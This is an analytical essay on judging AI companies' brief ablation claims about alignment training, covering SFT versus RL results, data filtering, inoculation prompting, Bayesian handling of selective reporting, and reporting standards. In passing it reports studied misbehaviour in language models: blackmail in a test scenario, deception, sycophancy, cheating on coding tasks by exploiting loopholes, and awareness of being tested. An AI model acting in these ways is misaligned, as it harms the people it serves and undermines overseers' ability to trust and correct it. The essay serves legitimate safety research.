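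DeepMind's list of what made the documents work is less certain than its main result. DeepMind recommends planning each document in detail, rewriting drafts and avoiding repeated plots, such as one where a character is annoyed with Gemini and then realises it was right, but says it didn't run comprehensive ablations of these choices. The team also used one of its tests, a five-turn conversation with an AI auditor, to improve the method, so the score on that test is weaker evidence than the other scores.

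### Does safety come from SFT or from RL?

Google DeepMind's success with SFT fits an earlier result from the same team. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the usual Gemini SFT, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through RL and any other later stages. The scores were very similar across tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team also compared responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The team had expected the later stages to matter more.

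The Gemini result seems to conflict with Anthropic's blackmail research, which found that alignment kept improving during RL, but they could both be correct. The RL in Anthropic's research specifically rewarded harmlessness, and DeepMind doesn't describe what Gemini's RL rewards. Gemini's SFT may have already produced most of the safety improvement that RL could, or its RL may have mainly targeted capabilities.

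In OpenAI's experiment, RL contained no safety training, yet alignment scores rose during RL on every conversation test except blackmail. On the multiple-choice questions, the scores of the version without documents stayed level or fell slightly. So whether RL improves alignment depends partly on the test, even within one training run. Some of the rise in conversation scores could also reflect the model's growing awareness of being tested, which OpenAI had seen in another capabilities run.

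DeepMind's result also doesn't rule out that RL contributes to Gemini's safety. In SFT, a model often learns from responses written by another model, which may itself have been trained with RL. The new model would then acquire some of the benefits of RL during SFT. DeepMind's next experiment shows that behaviour can pass between models in this way, and the team points out that a company could use RL to train a good behaviour into a teacher model and then pass it on through SFT.

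The recipes differ too much for either company's result to refute the other's. A direct test would be to train the SFT-only Gemini model with Anthropic's kind of harmlessness RL and measure it on both companies' tests. DeepMind warns against extending its finding to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

#### Why filtering often failed

Google DeepMind found that removing the bad examples from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly as a way to fix a model's bad habits, though it ought to help if the habits come from SFT. The habits included doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in Anthropic's scenario.

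The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that didn't show these habits. They paired the prompts with either Olmo's original responses or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash model on each set. Both habits appeared with the Gemini responses and were largely absent with the Olmo responses. Because the prompts were the same, the responses must have caused most of the difference.

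The researchers then looked at 734 prompts for which at least one of the responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the confusion about the year. Using Olmo's responses for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest prevented it. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the others, the confusion remained. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

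Deleting those examples in an ablation would show that they hardly mattered, while replacing them with better ones would show that they mattered a lot. The second result is more useful to a company that wants to get rid of a habit in its model. Giving the model a better response to learn from seems to work where deleting the examples doesn't, perhaps because without them the model falls back on behaviour that fits the rest of its training.

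DeepMind calls these results preliminary. The blackmail rate was noisier than the rate of confusion about dates, and almost every change to the responses affected it, including one that involved 89 of the 10,000 prompts. Olmo's low blackmail rate is also weak evidence of good values, because the model seldom noticed that blackmail was possible.

### Methods found by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study from Anthropic's fellows programme whose design included tests of whether results carry over. For each of ten problems, such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would reduce the problem. The agents experimented on open models of 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training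 on one GPU.

The agents tried to improve three to five public benchmarks for each problem. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They combined the shares by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets zero, where an ordinary average would give it 33%. This discourages methods that only suit one test.

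For each problem, the researchers held out a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-ranked method scored better than the untrained model on all ten. If the methods had no effect and each had an even chance of looking better, this would happen about one time in a thousand. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so there is good reason to be cautious about a company's ablation that reports only one benchmark.

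Some held-out benchmarks differed more than others from the tasks the agents had optimised for. For prompt injection, the agents optimised for simple text tasks, and the held-out test involved an agent using tools. For power-seeking, the held-out test used more games from a collection the agents had already been working on. The researchers also ran an automated audit in which another model invented new scenarios. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length.

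Chen and colleagues then used the methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements remained. They had picked each method partly for its score on the held-out benchmark, so the audit is better evidence here too. The result is some of the best evidence that alignment results from small proxy models can transfer to larger ones. However, 4.7 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model is only about 33 billion parameters, and the team didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks.

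The methods might also put a company off because they lowered instruction-following scores for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They passed the team's capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had gone through initial supervised training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. After more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This fits DeepMind's view that a company can do a lot for safety through training data alone. The 65% is probably slightly inflated, because it is the best of many attempts on the same audit. A similar score also doesn't mean the two models would stay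 equally aligned after more training.

### Inoculation prompting and filtered pretraining data

Other teams have tested inoculation prompting, which Anthropic researchers have reported using successfully. The developer trains a model on bad behaviour, such as cheating on a test, but adds an instruction that asks for or permits that behaviour. The model should then learn to cheat only when it sees the instruction, which the developer leaves out when people use the model.

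*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a success on two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models exploited a loophole in almost every task while they were trained with an added sentence in the prompt, but almost never did so after the researchers removed that sentence. The models were still able to cheat, and similar wording from a user might bring the behaviour back.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a variant meant to prevent this by replacing the written instruction with a label that the model learns in training. On a coding task, when given prompts designed to bring back cheating, Qwen and OLMo models cheated far less often with the variant than with ordinary inoculation prompting. Every method failed on Gemma, which already cheated almost every time it was asked to. On another task, models agreed with wrong answers more often with the variant than with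 the ordinary method. These experiments don't repeat Anthropic's training, but they give a company reason to test the method on its own model, and for each behaviour, before relying on it.

No one appears to have published a replication of a company's safety filtering of pretraining data. An outside team would need to know what the company removed, then pretrain one model with the dangerous material and one without it. DeepMind's failures with SFT filtering don't settle whether filtering pretraining data works, because removing a habit that runs through thousands of responses is a different problem from removing rare technical knowledge that a model may be able to learn only from the filtered material.

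## How much should a short ablation statement change a reader's mind?

Other teams have repeated very few of the companies' alignment experiments, so a reader often has to judge a technique from one sentence in which its developer reports that it worked. That sentence should usually raise the reader's confidence in the technique, by an amount that depends mainly on how likely the company was to publish it if the technique did nothing.

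### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | the method works) / P(evidence | the method does not work)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Even odds mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%.

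The reader's evidence is that the company published a statement about a successful experiment. If the company ran one experiment and would have published any success, this is as good as knowing that the experiment succeeded. It is much weaker evidence if the company ran 20 experiments and published the best result.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the difference with a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find money, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens a door to an empty room, the contestant should switch to the remaining door. But if the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the door with the money, switching always loses, even though the contestant sees the same empty room.

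A follow-up essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gives figures for another of Yudkowsky's examples. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter chose those three flips in advance, the coin has an 89% chance of favouring heads. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is 6%.

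The same reasoning applies to an ablation. Suppose a reader thinks a method has a 50% chance of working, and the company tests it once. If the method works, the probability that the test succeeds and the company publishes the result is 0.8. If it doesn't work, that probability is 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, so the published result raises the reader's belief that the method works from 50% to 94%.

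Now suppose the company tried 20 versions and mentions only one. The probability that it has a success to publish is about 0.95 if one or two of them work, and 0.64 if none does, as calculated earlier. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, and belief rises only to about 60%, although the published sentence may be identical.

That 60% is the reader's confidence that at least one of the 20 versions works. The reader should be less confident that the version the company describes works. If exactly one version works and the company picks at random among those that passed, it will pick the working one only about 56% of the time. The company would do better by choosing the version with the largest improvement.

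These figures assume that the tests are independent, that luck is the only source of error, and that the company publishes whenever it has a success. The reader's belief depends most on the probability of publishing when the method doesn't work. Raising that probability from 0.05 to 0.64 would cut the belief from 94% to 56%, whereas raising the probability of publishing when the method works from 0.8 to 1 would only increase it to 95%.

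The starting belief also matters:

| Belief before reading the statement | After, if the company made one attempt | After, if it made 20 and reported one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 14% |
| 50% | 94% | 60% |
| 80% | 98% | 86% |

Readers can choose their own starting belief, but only the company knows how many attempts it made. A reader who thinks one attempt and 20 attempts are equally likely should end up about 72% confident. This is below the midpoint between 94% (one attempt) and 60% (20 attempts) because a company that made 20 attempts is more likely to have something to publish, so the statement is evidence of hidden attempts.

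### What makes a statement stronger or weaker

A large effect is the best protection against selective reporting. The table uses a standard deviation of 5 points for the chance variation in a version's score, the high end of the range found in studies of repeated training.

| Apparent improvement | Chance that one useless version shows it | Chance that the best of 20 useless versions shows it |
|---|---|---|
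| At least 3 points | 27% | Almost 100% |
| At least 7 points | 8% | 81% |
| At least 12 points | 0.8% | 15% |
| At least 18 points | 0.02% | 0.3% |

If one working method in ten produces an improvement of 18 points or more, the likelihood ratio for such a result is about 31, even after 20 hidden attempts. That raises a reader's belief that the method works from 50% to 97%. At this size, though, a flawed experiment is a bigger worry than luck. A badly tuned baseline can produce an 18-point gap, and so can a model that has lost the ability to use the tools it would need to misbehave. Even a 1% chance of such a mistake lowers the likelihood ratio to about 8 and the reader's belief to 88%.

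Demanding large effects may also change how companies behave. Felgenhauer and Xu (2020), in *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation*, model a researcher who can persuade others of a surprising result either by trying experiments until one succeeds or by manipulating the evidence. A higher standard makes it harder to succeed through repeated experiments but may encourage manipulation. In an ablation, manipulation could mean making the training data more like the test.

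Repeated successes also strengthen the evidence. A useless version has a 5% chance of passing once, but only about a 0.01% chance of passing in three separately trained models. Even with 20 useless versions, the chance that at least one passes all three times is only about 0.25%. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) reaches a related result: someone who experiments in private and can hide failures can still persuade a sceptic by showing enough successes, if the experiments are precise enough. But if the person can show only a limited number of results, such as the single test reported in a one-sentence ablation statement, persuasion becomes impossible once they have too much at stake.

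#### A reason to expect the effect

A good explanation of why a method should work makes readers more confident in it before they read the ablation statement. Few readers would doubt that training Grok to refuse harmful requests makes it refuse more of them, so they might start out 95% confident. xAI's statement then adds little, because readers would mainly doubt whether the training helped "greatly", and xAI gives no baseline for judging that.

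The explanation should come before the result, since researchers can nearly always think of one afterwards. An explanation is more convincing if it predicts something else that turns out to be true. For example, Anthropic's account of the blackmail implied that a model would behave better when the scenario called it Claude, and Sonnet 4 did.

#### Admitting failures

A company's claim may deserve more confidence if the company also describes its failed variants, even though this can make it look less successful. If a company reports that three of the four versions it tried failed, the likelihood ratio is about 4.5 and a reader's belief rises to 82%, compared with 72% for a reader who has to guess whether the company made one attempt or 20. *Heads I Win, Tails?* says that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", since readers who know how someone selected the evidence can correct for it.

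This works only if the company lists all its failures, or at least says how many there were. A few colourful examples can make a report seem candid while leaving the number unknown. Google DeepMind's account of its work on Gemini is useful even without a count, because the team says it spent many weeks without success, and a reader can infer that there were many attempts.

#### Results that the company would rather not report

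Companies have little reason to search through 20 experiments for an embarrassing result, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain xAI's finding that Grok 4.20 cooperated with a harmful system prompt twice as often as Grok 4.

However, readers can't always tell which results go against a company's interest. OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved AI did little for its agents. This was disappointing, but the method came from another group, so OpenAI lost nothing by publishing the result. Admitting minor faults can also make a company's other claims more believable.

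#### Using the method

A company that uses a technique in its own released models presumably believes it works. That belief is additional evidence only if it rests on more than the published experiment, whose result may have been luck. Continued use over several releases is better evidence, particularly if the technique is expensive and the company has had chances to drop it. But companies sometimes keep a technique because nobody has tested removing it.

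#### When a favourable statement should lower belief

Readers can expect a company with a large research budget and a very effective technique to have impressive results. Suppose the probability that it would publish a 1-point improvement as its only evidence is 0.1 if the technique worked well and 0.2 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then one half, so a reader who started with 50% confidence that the technique worked well should drop to 33%. *Biased information as anti-information* argues that selected evidence for a belief can rationally lower someone's confidence in it.

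In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore any evidence people dislike. In the example with 20 attempts, the right response was still to move from 50% to 60%.

### When a company reports no effect

Some statements claim that a change did no harm. Microsoft AI, for example, says that filling most of its fine-tuning data with science and coding didn't damage safety. To assess such a claim, readers need to know the largest harmful effect that the results don't rule out.

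Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of 200 trials with a change to its training, and in 4% of 200 trials without it. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% margin of error is 3.8 percentage points either way, so the change could have nearly doubled the rate of misbehaviour. With 5,000 trials of each version, the margin would be 0.8 points.

The smaller test is also weak evidence in Bayesian terms. If the change doubled the rate from 4% to 8%, a test with 200 trials of each version would show no significant difference about 60% of the time. If the change had no effect, it would show none 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which raises a reader's confidence that the change had no effect from 50% to only 61%.

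Variation between training runs widens the bound further. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point and the company trained each version once, the bound is at least 2.8 points.

A company has a reason to run many tests when it hopes to find an improvement, but it can get the result it wants from a small test when it hopes to find no harm. This needn't be deliberate, since staff who expect no problem may stop after a quick check. If the company published the upper bound on the possible harm, readers could decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. A possible rise of 0.8 points might be tolerable for unnecessary refusals but not for sabotage.

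For their automated researchers, Chen and colleagues stated how large a drop in capability their check could reliably detect.

### Is silence bad news?

Readers can also learn from what a company leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or give a minimum, such as "at least six", but can't lie.

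If buyers paid the price of 50 apples for any unlabelled box, every seller with more than 50 would gain by labelling theirs. Buyers would then expect an unlabelled box to hold between 0 and 50 apples, or 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 would gain by labelling theirs too. This continues until only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain from a label. Buyers should therefore assume that an unlabelled box is empty and that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six.

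Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about a product. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. In a second version, the buyer has time for only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported.

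This argument implies that a company that doesn't say how many training runs its ablation used probably did only one. If it had done ten and got consistent results, it would have said so. Likewise, a company that doesn't name its baseline probably used a weak one, and "improves safety" without a figure probably means a small improvement.

Grossman and Milgrom both rely on assumptions that fit the sale of apples better than the reporting of ablations. Grossman's buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost, but outsiders can't count a company's abandoned experiments. Milgrom's buyer can tell whether the salesman has concealed something. But when an AI company doesn't report a result readers want, it may have nothing to conceal, because it never ran the comparison.

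#### When secrecy has commercial reasons

The argument also assumes that disclosure costs nothing. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose release would reduce the present value of a firm's future cash flows. *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu's lecture slides on a model of such costs, explains that when disclosure is costly, traders can't tell whether a firm is withholding bad news or good news.

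In the apple example, suppose labelling a box costs the seller the price of 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then do better by not labelling, and unlabelled boxes contain about 10 apples on average. If a label costs 25 apples, sellers with fewer than 50 don't label, and the average unlabelled box contains 25. If it costs 50 or more, nobody labels, so unlabelled boxes contain 50 apples on average and a missing label is no longer evidence that a box has fewer apples than usual.

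Readers' suspicion should depend on what a report leaves out. Post-training data is valuable to competitors, so a company's refusal to publish it is weak evidence about the quality of its ablation. Leaving out the number of runs, the baseline or the number of failed variants is more suspicious, because disclosing these would do the company almost no harm.

Even though these details are easy to report, their omission is weaker evidence when leaving them out is common practice. Few system cards give the number of training runs behind a claim about a technique, and the companies may not expect anyone to ask. An omission would be stronger evidence if most companies reported the number and one didn't.

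People also tend to be less suspicious than they should be according to the theory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. The first player usually disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many second players were not sceptical enough about the withheld information. On average, those who withheld information had accurately predicted how the others would react. If readers of system cards are similarly trusting, companies lose little by leaving out disappointing results.

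In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a firmer rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If a company can't show the evidence for a safety claim even to confidential reviewers, the paper could still mention the claim as context but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. They accept that some secrecy is justified but argue that a good reason for withholding evidence doesn't make the remaining evidence stronger. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since a commercial reason for secrecy gives readers less reason to infer that the hidden results are bad, but no reason to assume that they are good.

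### Reasons to trust the company

A company's staff see far more evidence than they publish. They can read transcripts, compare many tests and notice whether a technique keeps helping in later models. A one-sentence claim may summarise months of work that would convince most readers if they could see it.

A reader who knows that a company routinely repeats its successful experiments, even privately, can believe its short statements much more readily. Suppose the company that tried 20 versions retrained the winning version and published only if the new model also passed. The probability of publishing would fall from about 0.95 to 0.76 if the method works, and from 0.64 to 0.032 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio would rise from about 1.5 to 24, and the reader's belief that the method works would rise from 60% to 96%.

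Companies also have reputations to lose. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981), sellers can earn enough from future customers to make cheating current ones unprofitable. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises their argument as sellers maintaining high quality for the sake of future profits.

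Reputation works this way only if customers eventually find out whether the product was good. Users can discover that a model deceives them, but they are unlikely to learn whether a particular dataset made it more honest. Grossman considers a similar difficulty with cars, whose quality is hard to check even after purchase. His solution is a warranty against breakdowns, which buyers can easily observe. An AI company could offer a guarantee about how its model behaves, but a guarantee about why it behaves that way would be much harder to write.

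Researchers' personal reputations may do more to discourage exaggeration. Specialists at other companies will try a published method, and colleagues know about experiments that a paper omits. These pressures are stronger for a signed research post with detailed methods than for an anonymous sentence in a system card. They don't prevent every exaggeration, such as the reduction "to zero" in Kutasov and colleagues' introduction.

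Agreement between companies deserves some weight, but less than the number of companies suggests. *Heads I Win, Tails?* points out that readers can spot one biased reporter by comparing them with the others, but can't spot a bias that all the reporters share in this way. If every company tends to publish successes and forget failures, each of five favourable reports may leave out failed attempts. A report from a rival or critic is more useful, because rivals and critics have a motive to mention what the company left out.

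Trust in the staff is also hard to transfer to readers. An employee who has seen the full record may be right to be 99% confident, while an outsider who has seen only the published sentence is right to be only 70% confident. Narrowing that gap requires more disclosure or, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes, outside reviewers with access to non-public information.

### Three ways to treat missing information

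In 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research assessed an analysis by OpenAI. Its *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes three ways to treat undisclosed information. A reader can assume the best, that the missing facts support the company's conclusion; ignore undefended evidence and judge only from the facts provided; or assume the worst and ask whether the evidence would still be convincing if the company had selected it to persuade. OpenAI's analysis looked very reasonable to the reviewer when assuming the best and unconvincing when assuming the worst.

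A reader could apply the same approaches to a short ablation statement as follows:

| Missing detail | Assume the best | Ignore undefended evidence | Assume the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions tried | One | Unknown | Many, with only the best reported |
| Baseline | The same model without the component, equally well tuned | No comparison to rely on | An older or badly tuned model |
| Training runs | Several, with similar results | One | Several, with the disappointing ones left out |
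| Size of the effect | Large enough to matter | Unknown | Barely above zero |

In the worked example, a reader who assumes the best, a single attempt, would arrive at 94%. A reader who assumes the worst would arrive at 60% for 20 attempts, or less if the company tried more. Someone who ignores undefended evidence would stay close to the starting 50% after reading a bare sentence, because the sentence is itself an undefended claim. The 72% came from weighting the possibilities by how likely they are, which is the best approach in principle but requires a guess about how the company works.

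Often the reader doesn't need an exact probability. A developer looking for ideas can assume the best, because it will test the technique on its own model and a failed trial costs little. If a trial would cost a tenth of what a success would be worth, it is worth running whenever the chance of success is above 10%, and even the pessimistic reading gives 60%.

The standard is much higher for a company that wants to remove another safeguard because it trusts the technique. If the harm from being wrong would be 20 times the benefit from being right, the company should be more than 95% confident before going ahead. In the worked example, even a reader who assumed the best about the missing details would reach only 94%, so the company would need stronger evidence than the published sentence.

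## What should a report disclose?

Much of the doubt about a one-sentence ablation claim comes from facts that the company has but doesn't report. In the worked example, learning that the company had made 20 attempts instead of one lowered a reader's confidence from 94% to 60%. The company could state that number in a few words. A reporting standard for ablations can therefore be short, with one item for each of the main ways a claim can mislead.

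### Ten items

| Item | Error it exposes | Partial disclosure that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison: what the baseline had in place of the component, and how carefully the company tuned each version | A weak baseline, or a comparison with an earlier release | What the baseline was, and whether both versions got equal tuning; the settings can stay private |
| Starting model | An effect that exists only in small or partly trained models | Approximate size and stage of training |
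| Description and size of the data | Training examples that resemble the test, or a benefit that any extra training would bring | The kind of content, a rough size, and any resemblance to the test |
| Number of training runs of each version | A lucky run | Nothing less than the number |
| Uncertainty | A difference that chance could explain | The number of trials, from which readers can work out a rough margin |
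| Number of variants tried | A result that is only the best of many | A rounded count, with no description of the failures |
| How the company chose the test | A test picked because the method did well on it | Whether the choice came before the results |
| Held-out result | An improvement limited to tests that guided the training | A score and a one-line description of the test, or "none" |
| Side effects | A model that behaves well because it refuses too much or can't use its tools | What the company checked, and the largest deterioration it found |
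| Differences from the released model | An effect that later training removes | A list of the later stages |

The standard only requires a company to disclose what it did. A company that trained each version once, tried about 30 datasets and has no held-out test can comply by saying so. Its claim would be weak evidence, but readers would know that.

Some partial disclosures can mislead. For example, a narrow margin of error may leave out the variation between training runs, so a company that reports a margin should also give the number of runs and say which sources of randomness the margin covers.

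The term "variant" needs a definition, because a team may change dozens of small things over several months. A workable rule is to count every version that the team trained and then scored on a test of the relevant behaviour. An estimate such as "about 50" is good enough, particularly if the company also retrained the winning version and reports the new result.

If a company will answer only three of the ten questions, the most useful are probably those about the comparison, the number of runs and the number of variants. Readers can sometimes guess the other answers from the rest of a system card, but seldom these three.

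### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "ablations show that method X reduced deception". With invented numbers, the full statement might read:

> We replaced 20,000 ordinary dialogues in the SFT data with 20,000 dialogues about honesty (15 million tokens). This cut deception from 14% to 8% on 1,200 office scenarios chosen in advance (95% interval for the reduction: 2 to 10 points). We trained the model three times with the honesty dialogues and three times without them, always starting from the same pretrained 30-billion-parameter model. We tried seven versions of the data, chose one using other scenarios, and then retrained the model on it. On another team's test, which we used only once, deception fell from 11% to 8% (95% interval for the reduction: −1 to 7 points). Unnecessary refusals rose from 3% to 5%. The released model is larger and was trained with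 more RL.

This statement takes about 100 words and covers all ten items. Including one for each of ten claims would add only two or three pages to a 200-page system card. The company also keeps most of its secrets, since the statement reveals none of the dialogues, training settings or test prompts.

Readers learn from the extra words that the method probably helps in office scenarios, but that the improvement on the other team's test was half as large and could be zero. They also learn that the model became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. The original sentence would be equally true if the held-out improvement had been 6 points and refusals hadn't changed, so it can't help a developer decide whether the method is worth using.

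### What checklists have achieved elsewhere

None of the main reporting standards in medicine and machine learning covers alignment ablations, but several ask for similar information. There is some evidence on how well researchers comply with these standards.

CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised medical trials, dates from 1996, and its 2025 version has 30 items. Researchers have to state their main outcome, any changes they made to it after the trial began, how they chose the number of patients, and what harms they observed. They also have to include a diagram that shows how many patients dropped out at each step from recruitment to analysis. A similar diagram for an ablation could show how many versions the company trained, how many it abandoned and how many it reports.

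A 2012 Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues drew on evaluations of more than 16,000 trials to compare journals that endorsed the CONSORT reporting checklist with journals that didn't. Reporting looked more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in how many trials adequately described hiding upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients, a basic safeguard against bias. Even in the endorsing journals, only 45% did, compared with 22% elsewhere. Journals that endorse CONSORT may attract more careful researchers, so the checklist may not explain the whole gap.

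Trial registration deals with selective reporting more directly. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) checked 323 published trials and found that fewer than half had been adequately registered. In 31% of the adequately registered trials, the main outcome in the paper differed from the registered one. Registration let outsiders discover these changes, though it didn't prevent them.

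Registration may also have changed the results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. They found a significant benefit in 57% of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 8% of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome. Better ordinary care in the later trials could have made new treatments look less effective, so registration is probably not the only cause. Still, the drop is large and is what one would expect if researchers had previously chosen their outcomes after seeing the data.

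The machine learning conference NeurIPS requires researchers to submit a checklist with every paper. On it, they state whether they report error bars and which sources of variation the bars cover. Under the guidelines, they should also disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. These disclosures are close to the items on uncertainty and variants. But researchers may answer "no", and companies don't submit system cards to NeurIPS.

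An early version of the checklist had mixed results. Pineau and colleagues (2020) reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that the share of accepted papers with public code rose from under half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. The conference had also begun to encourage code submission, so the checklist may explain only part of the increase. In 36% of submissions, the researchers said that error bars didn't apply to their results. Bell and Kampman praised such checklists in 2021 but pointed out that their requirements were "never binding".

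*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a list of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning as a research tool, for instance to predict disease. The questions cover baselines, uncertainty and leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training data. Several would suit an ablation, but the list doesn't cover how companies train models to behave. There is little evidence so far on how well scientists follow it.

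The closest standard in subject matter is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed for the documents that AI companies publish with their models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, with examples of reporting the team considers exemplary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether companies have followed the standard since. STREAM covers tests of a model's abilities, so a company could meet every criterion without saying anything about the effect of a training method. An equivalent for ablations could borrow its format, including the examples.

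### Pre-registering a training run

Pre-registration applies the idea of trial registration to a single experiment. Before training, the team writes down its hypothesis, the versions it will compare, the number of runs, the test and the calculation that will decide the result. It then files the plan somewhere that records the date and any later changes.

Bell and Kampman note a debate over whether preregistration suits computational research, where finding good settings often takes exploration. They suggest that the plan could specify how to search for settings instead of the settings themselves, or that researchers could explore first and then test a hypothesis, as long as they clearly separate the two. The second approach suits alignment research well. A company could try as many datasets as it liked, pick the best, and register only the final comparison between that dataset and the baseline.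 This would add very little work if the company already planned to retrain the winning version.

Psychology journals go further with registered reports. Reviewers judge the question and the methods before the experiment, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the result. A company has no journal to hold it to this, but it could announce before training that its next system card will include the result of a particular ablation.

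If a plan contains information that the company wants to keep secret, the company can first publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document, and release the plan itself with the results. Anyone can then recompute the code to check that the company didn't alter the plan. A company could still publish hashes of 20 plans and release only the successful one, so readers should treat any plan it never releases as a probable failure.

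#### Marin's forecasts

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has used pre-registration for expensive training runs. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of its models, the team fitted a scaling law (a curve like the one Microsoft AI used for its baseline models) to a series of smaller models. The team then pre-registered a forecast of the final error for the largest model in the series, with 25 billion parameters, and the result was within 0.2% of the forecast. The forecast took a three-hundredth of the computing power of the run.

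That forecast is very accurate. By Qiu and colleagues' rough conversion, a 0.2% prediction error corresponds to a difference of only 3% or 4% in computing power.

The project repeated the exercise on a larger model in 2026. In a post titled *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang (2026) reports that the team forecast an error of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, and that the finished model did better. A lower error is good for the model, but the forecast was still wrong by some amount. A plan should say in advance how large a miss would count against the method.

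Marin's forecasts show that a team can commit publicly to a prediction before an expensive run, but they aren't ablations, because each concerns a single model, with no comparison version that lacks a component. The 25-billion-parameter model and the smaller models are also only pretrained, with no instruction tuning or safety training. Prediction error is much easier to forecast than behaviour because it falls smoothly as computing power grows. Marin finds that even scores on ordinary tests can stay near chance in small models while the underlying probabilities improve. A company couldn't expect to forecast a deception rate to within 0.2%, but it could still register in advance which version it expects to deceive less, and on which test.

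Marin's records are as useful an example as its forecasts. Marin says it records all its experiments as public entries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Selected Experiment Reports* gives short conclusions for many of them, with links to the discussion and training logs. One conclusion, that the "Llama3 tokenizer is the best", is as terse as any claim in a system card, but readers who doubt it can follow the links. The list doesn't cover everything the team tried, because it is curated by hand and includes only experiments with at least one run or report. Anyone counting failed variants would need to search the GitHub entries.

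Open records also let outsiders make predictions. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a forecast for a Marin model with about 535 billion parameters. The researchers finalized the forecast on 25 August 2026, using data from the first 4% of training, and compared it with measurements from later in the run.

Marin didn't plan everything in advance. While training its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin changed one setting to suit the number of chips available, then changed it back. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Marin chose a training schedule partly because that schedule let it decide later when to lower the learning rate. A registered ablation can allow changes like these if the company makes them to both versions of the model and reports them.

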